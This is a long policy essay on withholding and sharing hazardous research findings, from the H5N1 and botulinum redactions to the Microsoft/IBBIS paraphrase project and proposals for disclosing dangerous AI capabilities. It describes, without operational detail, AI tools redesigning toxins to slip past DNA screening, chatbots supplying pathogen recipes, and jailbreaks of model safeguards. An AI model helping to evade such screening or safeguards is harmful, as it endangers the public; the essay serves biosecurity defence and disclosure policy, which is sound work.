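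Less than a year after getting the strain, CDC scientists found that the antitoxin already in the national stockpile protected mice. Studies on nerve cells supported this, as NPR's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014) reported that December. The toxin was a hybrid of two known types. Susan Maslanka, the CDC study's lead author, guessed in comments quoted by CIDRAP that the California team had used an older and weaker antitoxin. Government scientists who knew of the CDC's early results published the sequence in December 2014, after 14 months of secrecy. Other scientists had to work out the sequence again from the strain.

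The journal made release conditional on an antitoxin. One turned out to exist already, but nobody could discover this without testing the strain, which Arnon would not hand over. A condition like this can keep information secret for years if the person withholding it also controls the test of whether the condition has been met. An end date, or a deadline for giving someone else the strain, would have avoided the problem. Keim proposed something similar in 2015. He approved of the redaction, but thought that the California team should have shared the strain sooner, perhaps before publication, and that researchers could have received the sequence in confidence.

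The strain's sequence is no longer secret, but the name of its toxin is still disputed. The CDC group argued that "type H" was wrong because an antitoxin for type A neutralises the toxin. The California team still used the name when it published the strain's complete genome in *Closed Genome Sequence of Clostridium botulinum Strain IBCA10-7060 Type Bh* (Dover, Barash and colleagues, 2021). But the justification for withholding the sequence was the claim that there was no defence against the toxin, and that claim was wrong.

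### Three objections to redaction

The WHO participants' point about knowledgeable scientists is the inference objection, that redaction is futile if experts can fill in the gaps. The H5N1 case offers some support for it. CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012) reports that Fouchier said his team and Kawaoka's had found some of the same mutations, which was "a shock to me and to Yoshi". If two groups found some of the same mutations, a third might too. But these were two of the world's leading flu laboratories, and they found the mutations by doing experiments, not by reading a redacted paper. The WHO participants had also read the full versions along with the redacted ones, and a gap looks easier to fill when you already know what belongs in it. Their report does not describe any attempt to have scientists reconstruct the details from the redacted text alone.

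How much an expert can infer also depends on which details are missing. An expert can often guess which standard technique another laboratory used, but can't deduce the exact gene sequence of a toxin from one baby's sample. Months before the CDC results came out, Rummel suspected that the supposed new toxin was a hybrid of known ones. He was right, but he still couldn't give diagnostic laboratories a sequence to look for.

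Keim accepted in 2011 that the H5N1 details would eventually get out, as those of nuclear bombs had. In CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011), he defended redaction as a way to give vaccine and drug development a head start. This argument is good if somebody uses the time, but weaker if the details are already circulating. Many flu researchers had seen the H5N1 papers by February 2012. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist who thought nobody should have funded the experiments, expected the remaining details to leak online, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*.

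The second objection is that an attacker can learn from the headline alone that the goal is reachable, which Bostrom calls an idea hazard. Removing the details doesn't prevent this. The NSABB wanted to publish the conclusion that H5N1 could spread between mammals because many people doubted it, and a would-be attacker may have doubted it too. Removing the details may even draw attention to them by suggesting that they are worth finding. Avoiding the hazard requires saying nothing in public, but then nobody outside a small circle can prepare. I see no sign in the record that silence was still possible for H5N1, since Fouchier had announced the result before the board gave its advice.

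Critics also object that nobody can replicate a redacted study, and that readers need the data to judge its conclusions. Casadevall and colleagues list these two objections first among the usual scientific arguments against redaction. The botulinum case supports both, but it also suggests a remedy, since replication requires only that some competent people without a stake in the result have the details. The CDC and a few other laboratories, which had restricted access to the strain, corrected the error before anyone published the sequence.

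Redaction is less able to protect a detail when more people need it to act on a warning. A handful of specialist laboratories could test an antitoxin, but the H5N1 mutations were most useful to people watching for flu in birds and patients across many countries. The WHO group doubted that so many people in so many places could keep the mutations confidential.

David Relman, the microbiologist who later tested a chatbot for an AI company, supported withholding the toxin sequence in 2013. But he warned that the strategy would endanger research if people withheld data "casually, arbitrarily, or frequently". AI companies could have to decide whether to withhold details about every new model.

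### When readers have AI models

The WHO participants were thinking of knowledgeable scientists as the readers. An AI model might let less knowledgeable readers fill the same gaps and let experts fill them faster. The H5N1 and botulinum cases are too old to show how well this would work. The chats that scientists showed The New York Times are more recent, but they are only indirect evidence. The models in those chats included hazardous information in their answers to questions, which is different from restoring a particular missing passage. Restoring a passage is harder because only certain answers are correct, although the surrounding text makes it easier by narrowing the possibilities.

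In a simple, direct test, someone who holds the full document would give the redacted version to several models, ask them to fill the gaps, and grade the answers against the original. The virologist could do this before releasing anything, as long as she used systems that would not store or pass on the text. If the models did well, she would have a reason to cut more. Poor answers would be weaker evidence that she had cut enough, because a more persistent questioner or a later model might do better.

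The inference objection probably strengthens most where the missing part is standard technique, which a model may have seen many times in training. It strengthens less where the missing part is an unpublished measurement or sequence, although an attacker could also use a substitute that worked. The virologist's correction should be hard to guess, since she had never seen it in print, but at least one model has already supplied it.

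A reader who uses a model to fill in removed details also has to know which guess is right. If the model offers ten plausible corrections, a novice may be unable to choose between them, while an experienced virologist could discard most of them. Gap-filling would then help skilled attackers more than unskilled ones. Clues in the document, such as the passage lengths visible in STREAM's sample redaction, reduce this protection because they would help an attacker check a guess. The public version could omit such clues while reviewers still see them.

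The headline also becomes more useful to an attacker, because it is easier to act on. In 2011, anyone who wanted to follow up the news about H5N1 needed a high-containment laboratory, ferrets and considerable skill. Following up the news that a certain model gives expert help with a pathogen takes an account and a few evenings. This makes it easier to start, but the attacker would still have to do the laboratory work afterwards.

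The objection that redaction prevents replication may be weaker for biology papers. If a model can restore a missing method, redaction gives less protection, but it also holds back less science, because honest laboratories can use the model too. The restored method might be wrong, though, and a laboratory that failed to repeat the result would not know whether the error was in the original finding or in the model's version of the method. Replicating a capability report requires access to the model, which the developer controls, and the prompts, which the virologist holds. Unless they give both to somebody independent, readers of her redacted report will be in much the same position as Johnson and Rummel were in 2013.

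## Giving withheld details to people who need them

A redacted warning is more useful if the people who can act on it can get the missing details. Restricted access means giving them only to approved people, on stated conditions. Biologists had no way to do this when they needed it for the H5N1 papers. In November 2012, months after the journals had printed both papers, NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) still described decisions about distribution as "binary". Researchers could publish openly, or the government could restrict the work severely, for example by classifying it. The board wanted governments, publishers and scientists to discuss an option in between, but it did not design one.

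Philip Campbell of *Nature* doubted that anyone could give withheld details to the people who need them. According to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), he asked a committee in 2016 who would hold the data, who would choose the readers and by what criteria, and how a university could keep the details confidential once it had them. *Nature* had decided in 2012 that it would neither redact key findings nor send them to selected recipients. His questions are a fair test for any steward, meaning the body that holds withheld material and decides who may see it.

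### Legal obstacles

US law made it harder to build a middle option between open publication and classification. Under NSDD-189, a 1985 presidential directive, the results of federally funded fundamental research should be open unless the government classifies them or a statute says otherwise. Classification suits weapons laboratories, but it would keep details from most of the world's flu researchers, who have no US security clearance. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, and David Relman told the National Academies that some biology falls into a grey area between open and classified. Restricting this research would require a new statute or a change to the directive.

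Export controls can also complicate sharing withheld details. The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* explains that Commerce Department rules cover listed pathogens and toxins and technical information about them, and that violators risk fines and prison. Fundamental research is exempt, but only if scientists would ordinarily publish it and no funder requires a security review first. A funding agency that asks to check a paper for dangerous details can therefore remove the exemption. According to the National Academies, scientists who voluntarily accept limits on what they communicate may also lose the exemption.

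Kimberly Strosnider and Doron Hindin, two lawyers who advised the Academies, pointed out that researchers can often avoid the Commerce rules by publishing. If the work is unclassified and otherwise unrestricted, publishing it removes the controls, however dangerous the content. A scientist could be free to post a method online but need a licence to send it in confidence to a trusted colleague abroad.

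Giving controlled information to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export, called a "deemed export", so a laboratory may need licences for some of its own staff or have to keep them off a project. The rules depend on nationality, which is a poor guide to who will keep a secret. Two US citizens who exchange the same information at home have exported nothing, even if one of them is careless or malicious.

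If a government agency keeps the details, it might have to release them under freedom-of-information law. Anyone can request records from a US federal agency under the Freedom of Information Act. The agency can refuse on several grounds, including that the material is classified, protected by another law or a company's confidential business information, but the act has no general exemption for dangerous science. Stephen Arnon worried that California's public records law could also force the release of such details. The federal act does not cover private non-profit organisations.

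The last obstacle was an international agreement. Under the World Health Organization's Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, countries provide samples of flu viruses and expect a share of the benefits from research on them. The Congressional Research Service warned that some of these countries might see restricting the results as a breach of the agreement and send fewer viruses, a problem that changing US law would not have solved.

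Some of these obstacles matter less for a capability report. NSDD-189 concerns federally funded research, so it does not stop an AI developer from restricting its own findings, and AI has no equivalent of the flu agreement. Export controls could still complicate sharing the virologist's transcript, because it may contain controlled information about a listed pathogen, she does not intend to publish it, and the best person to check it may be a foreign national. A developer that consults its lawyers only after receiving a report like hers could lose much of the three weeks.

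### The Paraphrase Project

Microsoft and its partners made the best-documented attempt at a middle option. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check orders for dangerous sequences. In October 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann were preparing a case study for a workshop when they found that AI tools could redesign a well-known toxin so that the software missed it. *Preventing the next bioweapon*, an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, says that four companies' systems let through nearly all the redesigned sequences. The biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council came to the workshop and told Horvitz that he probably shouldn't distribute the paper.

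The team followed coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the security practice of telling those who can fix a flaw before telling the public. Wittmann recalled on a Microsoft Research podcast that the major screening platforms had a fix within a week or two. The work stayed confidential for ten months while the team extended its tests from one toxin to 72 proteins and the companies improved their software. The team briefed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group that now has more than 40 members in 10 countries, around July 2024. A preprint followed that December, and *Science* published the full paper, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), in October 2025.

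*Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, the preprint by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, reports that by then the updated tools caught an average of 97% of the redesigned sequences that computer predictions rated as more likely to work like the original protein. Nobody made any of the proteins in a laboratory, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic. The average could also hide a weak tool. The design tools used in the test were already two years old when James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a DNA maker that took part, suggested repeating the study every six months. The result is good evidence that the fixes worked against the attack the team had found, which the team needed to know before publishing, but it is much weaker evidence about newer attacks.

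*Science* rejected the first version of the paper because it was too vague for anyone to reproduce. The authors had left out sensitive details and explained why, but the reviewers wanted some of them restored. A reviewer of the botulinum papers had made a similar complaint in 2013, and that journal published them without the details. The *Science* authors had to find a way to supply theirs.

They asked the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation, to act as steward. Tessa Alexanian, its technical lead and one of the paper's authors, explained on the podcast how they decided what to hand over. For each kind of data, they asked whether releasing it would make an attack easier than it already was with public tools. Much of the material passed this test, and the *Science* paper contains a lot that the preprint had left out. The authors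 sorted the rest into three tiers:

- the redesigned protein sequences
- the sequences together with the screening results for each
- the software that produced them.

Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* says that applicants for access must give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and that a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Approved users sign an agreement suited to the material, including a promise not to disclose it. Alexanian said most people with a recognisable institution and a reason should get access, as should people with a good explanation for having no institution. IBBIS promises to tell refused applicants why and invites them to reply if they disagree.

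Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently, following the model of a hundred-year study of AI that Horvitz had helped set up at Stanford. Under the rules, IBBIS can release material when the risk subsides, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS could not continue. Campbell's first two questions therefore have answers. His third has only a partial answer, because a signed promise gives readers a reason to be careful but cannot rule out a leak.

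The scheme clearly improves on the botulinum case, in which Arnon both made the discovery and decided who could check it. But those roles are still not fully separate, because Microsoft paid for the scheme and an author of the paper works for the steward. A scientist who suspects that the 97% figure is wrong has to apply to an organisation with ties to the people who reported it. Keeping those people off the committee that handles such requests would help.

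IBBIS does not appear to have published how many requests it has granted or refused, so outsiders can't tell whether honest researchers get the data promptly or whether the committee ever turns anyone down. Publishing the number of applications and refusals, the waiting times and the applicants' countries would be useful and would not help an attacker.

The process was also slow. Wittmann said that the team spent between a year and a half and two years working out what to publish and how, far longer than the first fix took. Much of that delay came from being the first to do this, and Alexanian said that IBBIS was already discussing similar arrangements with other people who hold hazardous data. The virologist could copy the private warning and quick fix within her three weeks, but she could use the rest of the process only if a steward, a committee and a standard agreement were already in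 place.

### Tiered access to AI tools and data

The IBBIS scheme protects the data and software from one study. Two proposals from early 2026 would apply the same idea much more widely. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), covers AI tools trained on biological data, such as those that predict how a change to a virus would affect it. The framework sets four levels of risk and would require less proof from users who reach a tool through an application programming interface (API), which lets them send requests without holding a copy.

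| Risk level of the tool | Who may have a full copy | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 (low) | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3 (medium) | Legitimate users with a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4 (high) | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs the tool | Legitimate users with a reason |

The checks become stricter as the tool's risk increases. An institutional email address may be enough for a low-risk tool. For a medium-risk one, the host might hold a video call or ask for identity papers and look at the applicant's publications. For the riskiest, it would look at grant documents and perhaps contact someone else at the applicant's institution. Companies that make DNA already go further when a customer orders a sequence resembling a pathogen's.

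The API matters because the host can watch for unusual requests and cut off a user. Once a full copy is public, nobody can take it back, and anyone who has it can remove its safeguards. Controlling access works less well for a capability report, which is easier to remember than tens of thousands of protein sequences. A steward could show the virologist's transcript on a screen that prevents downloading, much as Carter and Butchello suggest for the riskiest models, but an expert could remember the correction after reading it once.

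The other proposal, Biosecurity Data Levels, restricts the data such tools learn from. Bloomfield, Black, Crook and colleagues published it in *Science* in February 2026. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), an essay by an academic at the University of Virginia, describes its five tiers, BDL-0 to BDL-4, as modelled on the safety levels of biology laboratories. Each tier adds to the restrictions of the one below. The restrictions focus on new data about viruses, especially data that link genetic changes to properties such as transmissibility, and most biological data would stay open. Two existing models give some support for the idea. ESM3 did much worse on tasks involving viruses when its developers left viral proteins out of its training, and Evo 2 showed a similar weakness.

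Data controls have to be in place early, because restricting access to a dataset achieves little once a model has learned from it and the developer has released a full copy of the model. NTI's framework can still help after training if the developer has kept the model behind an API. Neither proposal covers the virologist's problem, in which a general-purpose chatbot gives an expert correction in conversation, although the checks on users would be easy to apply there too.

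Sorting such conversations into tiers requires a way to tell which questions are dangerous. *BioTIER* (2026) provides 542 prompts, chosen by experts and labelled to support different levels of access, and aims to restrict only a tiny fraction of biological information. Some developers already vet users. Organisations can apply for wider use of OpenAI's models in biology through *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, which asks about the organisation and its plans. Scientists who want to work with restricted keywords or sequences can fill in Biohub's *Request for Research Access* form, though approval may take up to 30 days.

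The virologist can't wait thirty days. But these developers are compiling lists of people whose identity and work have been checked, and a steward could approve a few of them in advance to read urgent reports. Those people would have to consent, and they would also have to pass a separate check for conflicts of interest, because permission to use a developer's model doesn't make someone a suitable judge of that developer's mistakes.

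### The risk of a leak

Every approved reader might leak the details. Suppose each of *n* readers independently has probability *p* of leaking in any one year. Each reader then keeps the secret for a year with probability 1 − *p*. All *n* readers must do this in each of *t* years to prevent a leak, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*nt*</sup>.

If *p* is 0.5% and the secret has to last two years, the chance of a leak is about 18% with 20 readers and about 87% with 200. The length of time matters as much as the number of readers. With 20 readers over ten years, the chance is 63%, the same as with 100 readers over two years. Halving *p* through better vetting has about the same effect as halving the number of readers, and either change lowers the two-year chance for 200 readers to 63%.

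These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured *p* for scientists with hazardous data. A single success is weak evidence of its value. At the assumed rate of 0.5% a year, a group of 30 would have about an 88% chance of keeping a secret for ten months, so the Paraphrase team's discretion would be expected even at that rate.

Real readers also don't leak independently. Careless people tend to work in careless laboratories, so leaks may cluster, which lowers the chance of at least one leak for the same average *p*. The risk of a break-in at the steward's server raises that chance, and this risk stays the same however few readers there are. The formula also treats all leaks alike. A reader who mentions the correction to a colleague does less damage than one who posts it online, although the colleague, whom nobody vetted, might then leak it too.

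Even so, the arithmetic helps explain why restricted access looked hopeless for H5N1, which had many readers in many countries, and reasonable for the toxin. A capability report is more like the toxin case if a developer and a few checkers can deal with it, and more like H5N1 if the same flaw affects every company's models or if hospitals and health agencies also have to prepare.

### Fairness to outsiders and poorer countries

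Giving the details to fewer people is safer, but whoever chooses the recipients will tend to choose people like themselves. Carter and Butchello's interviewees warned that tests of legitimacy favour established, well-funded institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly those in the Global South. A researcher at a small public laboratory may have no institutional email address and few publications, but could still be the first to see an outbreak.

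Suspicion of American motives makes this worse. Piers Millett, a biosecurity specialist, told the National Academies that many developing countries suspect the United States of raising concerns about dual-use research to protect its technological lead. Restricting data to a list that Americans control would seem to confirm that suspicion. Carter and Butchello also heard that some foreign users might avoid a platform run by the US government. They heard, too, that some scientists may be reluctant to identify themselves to any platform in case their research interests lead to intimidation or funding cuts.

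An API can widen access as well as restrict it. A scientist without powerful computers or programming skills can't do much with a full copy of a large model, but could send requests to a hosted one. Hosted access works well when the withheld item is a tool. It doesn't help someone who needs to read a document, and it lets the host see what everyone is working on.

One interviewee wanted people rather than automated checks to assess applicants, because a person can accept an unusual explanation. A person can also reject an application out of prejudice, and discretion makes this harder to detect. Giving applicants written reasons and a right of reply, as IBBIS does, is a partial safeguard. A stronger one would be an appeal to someone who did not make the first decision, with some reviewers from the countries most likely to need the material.

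Making access fairer can add readers and so raise the risk of a leak, but a steward can often choose different readers instead of more. If ten laboratories are enough to test a countermeasure, they need not all be in North America and Europe. Including a laboratory from a country that supplied the virus might also do more to keep samples coming than any assurance from the US government.

Scientists who discover hazardous things also need a reason to use the scheme. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*, whose author sits on academic promotion committees, says these committees took years to give credit for open software and most would not see a managed release as a comparable achievement. A young researcher who hands data to a steward may therefore lose both time and credit. Journals could reduce the penalty by treating a deposit with a recognised steward as meeting their data-sharing rules,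 as *Science* did for the Paraphrase team.

### Ending the secrecy

Because the risk of a leak grows every year, a steward should assume that the details will probably get out and use the time before they do. Imperiale described the aim as temporarily slowing access. Relman suggested using the delay for research to make the information less dangerous, so that the steward could then release it to everyone. Other participants at the same meetings preferred to focus on regulation and technical defences, and worried that people would keep information secret and then take no counter-measures. The delays in the botulinum case support their concern.

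To avoid such delays, a release rule should name an event that someone other than the steward can confirm. Microsoft's summary of the IBBIS rules gives the condition as "when the risk subsides", which leaves the judgment to the committee. The virologist's prompts could be released once an independent tester confirms that they have stopped working. The correction in her transcript might be released once the same information has appeared in a journal, or once a treatment for the disease is widely available.

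The rule also has to specify what happens if nobody acts. If the material becomes public automatically on a fixed date, something lethal could be released because a busy committee missed the deadline. But the committee could forget about the material for decades if it stays secret by default. A compromise is to keep it secret but require the steward to announce each renewal, give a general reason, and let an outside reviewer challenge the decision. The steward could also move material down a tier, which would let more scientists apply for access without making it public.

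Withheld details have to be released faster in an emergency. Under the proposal for Biosecurity Data Levels, expert panels would lift restrictions during an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a second essay by the Virginia academic, tests this against the events of 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus openly on 10 January, and vaccine developers were using early data before the WHO declared a pandemic in March. Much of the research on how the virus entered cells and escaped antibodies might have fallen into the top two tiers. A panel would have had to release it before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was, and might not have met in time.

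This is a thought experiment, and the panel might have acted quickly. But a rule that waited for the WHO to declare a pandemic would have given access about two months too late. A safer design would give approved outbreak laboratories access as soon as a new disease starts to spread between people, and let the panel decide afterwards whether to continue that access. The laboratories would need to be on the list already, with their agreements signed.

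## How a report is first received and passed on

A list of approved readers helps only after somebody has reported the danger to the people who keep the list. Researchers who come across a dangerous capability may not know that such people exist. In 2021, one group had to work out whom to tell.

### The 2022 toxic-molecule case

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company in North Carolina, uses AI to look for new medicines. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited the company to speak at a conference about how such software could be misused. The company's researchers had never considered the question, so they tried it with their own software. Within hours, the software proposed thousands of molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, including a known nerve agent, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence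 could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). Nobody made any of the molecules, so nobody knows how many of the new ones would have been as poisonous as predicted.

The scientists and disarmament experts at the conference heard about the finding first. Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins then described it in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022. They withheld details of their approach from readers but let the reviewers see them. In *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Ekins recalls that Spiez Laboratory approved the text before submission. The authors had already censored the text, but the editor and reviewers cut more details. Publication took five months, and the journal accidentally released the article before telling the authors.

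A government laboratory and a journal had therefore both checked the article, which is more than most papers get. But nobody had the job of warning other governments, or other companies with similar software. Ekins says White House staff were among those who got in touch in March 2022, the month the article came out, and he also mentions a phone call from the FBI. Some companies got in touch with business ideas. He credits publication with drawing attention to the problem, but still asks, "should it have even happened?"

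"Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery" called for a reporting structure or hotline to the authorities. According to King's College London, people would use it to report a lapse, or someone developing toxic molecules for non-medical purposes. The paper's own finding would not have fitted this description very well, because it was a capability and there was no suspect to report.

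Someone with good personal contacts can report a danger without a hotline. In 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a former UN weapons inspector, briefed officials in the building next to the West Wing of the White House. He brought a sealed container that, according to Hersman and Nelson (2026), held a dozen test tubes of ingredients for a pandemic agent. He said that a chatbot had given him the recipe and suggested targets. Few testers could get such a meeting.

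### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

Software security has had a routine for such warnings for decades. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has taken reports of software flaws since 1988, and coordinated vulnerability disclosure usually goes like this:

1. The finder privately tells the company that makes the software. If the company has no address for reports or doesn't answer, the finder tells a coordinator such as CERT.
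2. The company reproduces the flaw and judges how serious it is.
3. The coordinator looks for other companies whose products have the same flaw, and tells them too.
4. Everyone agrees to an embargo, often of a few months, while the companies write a patch.
5. The companies release the patch, the coordinator publishes an advisory, and the finder can publish and take the credit.

The embargo requires the finder to wait before publishing, but it also gives the company a reason to hurry, because the company knows the flaw will eventually become public. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) value this arrangement because no single company can suppress a finding indefinitely.

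The routine suited the Paraphrase team because DNA-screening software can be patched. It also works fairly well for jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards), though developers disagree. Google has argued that disclosure programmes are the wrong tool for jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks.

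A dangerous capability is harder to fix than a jailbreak. The knowledge that lets a model correct a virologist's failed experiment also makes it useful to honest virologists, so the developer may not want to remove it. A filter can hide the knowledge from most users, but somebody may get around the filter. Without a real patch, the embargo on the report's details has no natural end, and the model's correction stays dangerous even if the filter works.

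More people also need to know about a dangerous capability than about a software flaw, which mainly concerns the makers of particular products. A capability may concern rival developers, DNA makers and health agencies too. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests a coordination centre that sends out reports by tag, so that a developer could subscribe to reports about its own model and an agency to reports about cybersecurity. This would be an efficient way to send a short notice but a reckless way to send a transcript, because every subscriber would get a copy.

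Nobody can recall a model whose weights are public. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026 when the US government forced it to. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) points out that defenders have time to prepare only if attackers don't know about the capability or can't get a model that has it. Before release, both conditions may hold. Once the weights are public, defenders have time only while attackers don't know about the capability, and a careless warning could reveal it to them.

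### The clearinghouse proposal

O'Brien and colleagues adapted the software routine to AI after interviewing 66 experts. They proposed a clearinghouse that would receive and sort reports of dangerous capabilities, then pass them to people who can defend against those capabilities. Reports could come from developers, hired testers, government evaluators or independent researchers. They preferred that Congress create the clearinghouse inside the US government, and wanted the law to require reports from developers of the most capable models.

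The weakest part of the scheme is its definition of what should trigger a report, as the authors more or less admit. They borrow it from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023. The definition covers high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health, for example by making it much easier for non-experts to produce biological weapons. Many of the experts they interviewed thought such definitions too vague. One company might report everything to avoid punishment, while another might report nothing because it wasn't sure the law would protect it. Even if everyone used the same severity scale, "high" could mean ten expected deaths to one reader and a thousand to another.

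As a remedy, the authors suggest imitating a method that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, uses for software flaws. CISA asks a few questions about each flaw, such as how easily an attacker could exploit it, and uses the answers to choose an action such as "track" or "act". Agreed thresholds might have helped in June 2026. Anthropic called the trigger for the government's order a narrow jailbreak, and the two sides had no shared set of facts, according to *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026). The government let the models return on 30 June.

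The clearinghouse would have 15 staff and a budget of about $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. Its staff would check that each report was in the right category and send it to that category's working group of agencies, companies and outside experts. The Department of Health and Human Services would lead the group on biological weapons, which would include the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity; Homeland Security would lead on chemical weapons; the National Nuclear Security Administration on nuclear and radiological weapons; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency on both cyberattacks and manipulation. No existing agency was the obvious lead for models that act autonomously, so the clearinghouse would keep those reports. Reports of threats that could kill hundreds of people or more would go to the President and the National Security Council.

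Two hypothetical scenarios illustrate how the working groups would operate. In the first, a developer discovers during training that its model is very good at breaking into critical infrastructure. CISA confirms this, agencies use the model to find and patch the weaknesses, and a hostile country that builds a similar model a year later achieves little with it. In the second, academics find that a biological design tool has become much better at designing viruses. A military laboratory confirms the finding, and the agencies ask for tighter limits on access to the tool while they work on better DNA screening and vaccines. The cyber scenario ends well because software can be patched, but the biology scenario ends with work on defenses still under way.

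O'Brien and colleagues say that the clearinghouse should take only the minimum it needs to direct a report. But their list of what a report should contain includes a full account of every dangerous-capability test on the model, with the results, and the location of the computers used to train it. A file with all of this would be valuable to a spy. A short notice for sorting and a longer file for the working group would fit that principle better.

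Little of what Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee proposed in *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (2024) exists in that form. They wanted to put their clearinghouse in the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which already received companies' test results under Executive Order 14110. They warned that the next administration might overturn that reporting requirement, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Hersman wrote in July 2026 that government and industry had no pre-established way to share information about biological risks. She proposed an "AI Threat Fusion Center" where companies and intelligence agencies could exchange classified information. It would help developers understand real attackers, but because she designed it for companies and agencies, an independent tester might still need another way to report a finding.

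### Who can receive a report in late 2026

According to *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), a government body that receives reports needs security to protect the information, expertise to understand it, the capacity to act on it, and independence. These are reasonable criteria for other recipients too, but it is hard to find one that meets all four.

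Developers have the expertise and can act fastest, but they aren't independent, and some are hard to reach. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no channel for disclosing flaws. Among the leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report jailbreaks in August 2026, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. For biological and chemical weapons, a researcher first had to be accepted into a bounty programme and sign a confidentiality agreement, which could stop them from warning other developers or a government. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks is open to anyone and lets people report the same jailbreak to other companies. The authors suspect that it is more open because of government pressure over Fable 5, and they would like the same for biology. (Gleave runs FAR.AI,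 which tests models for several developers, so he has both experience of these channels and an interest in them.)

The Frontier Model Forum can pass a warning between rivals. Under an agreement from March 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share information about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern". They may use this information only for safety and security, for instance to improve tests or filters. The Forum reports concrete improvements in the first year but doesn't say how many capabilities its members have disclosed to each other. It still only plans to explore sharing with governments. Companies outside the agreement, such as SpaceXAI, don't get warnings this way, and one of them might have the most dangerous model.

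In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards institute, is probably the most natural government recipient. Hersman lists it among the bodies through which companies can voluntarily alert the authorities. O'Brien and colleagues considered it as one possible home for the clearinghouse when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. They thought companies might speak more freely to it because it isn't a regulator, but that also means it can't order a developer to delay a release. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* recommends that CAISI also evaluate biological design tools, which would give it more of the expertise it needs to judge reports about them.

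The UK AI Security Institute tests models before release, so it should have people who can understand a capability report. It has described exchanging information as one of its main functions, and it works with CAISI. But an American tester who sends it a controlled biological finding may be exporting that finding.

According to Reuters, six companies agreed under the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026 to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. An auditor might discover that a company had ignored a warning, but neither commitment gives the virologist a place to send one.

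People who don't know which of these bodies to approach can use a new form described in *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The paper compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that only three let people report anonymously. It also found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors whose models might have the same flaw. The new form has six required questions and can send one report to many developers, agencies and databases at once, including CERT. The virologist could use it to avoid writing to each of them separately, but she should send only a first notice this way, because the correction is hazardous and could reach dozens of inboxes.

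### Staged intake: a worked example

Suppose a clearinghouse like the one O'Brien and colleagues describe exists, and the virologist writes to it three weeks before the release. She could reveal her evidence in stages, so that each person learns only what they need for the next step.

In her first message, on day 1, she gives the domain (biology) and the severity, which she considers high enough to delay a release. She doesn't name the pathogen or describe the model's answer. If the form has room, she can add the release date and her qualifications, which help the reader judge how urgent the message is without helping an attacker.

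A message this vague is easy to ignore, but a more detailed one may be ignored too. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed the safety address of SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a jailbreak that worked on a wide range of harmful requests. He included screenshots and redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. A deadline for the recipient is a better remedy. A 2022 US law gives operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report a serious cyber incident, and a clearinghouse could similarly promise that a person will answer each severe report within one day.

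False alarms make that promise harder to keep. Suppose that 1,000 reports arrive in a year and 10 of them describe a serious capability. A first reader who recognises nine of those 10, discards the other, and wrongly passes on 10% of the remaining 990 sends the specialists 9 + 99 = 108 reports, of which one in 12 is serious. If each takes two days to check, checking them all takes about one person's working year. Now suppose that publicity raises the total to 10,000 reports, still with 10 serious ones. The same reader again discards one serious report and sends the specialists 1,008 reports, of which one in 112 is serious. Checking those within a year takes about nine people.

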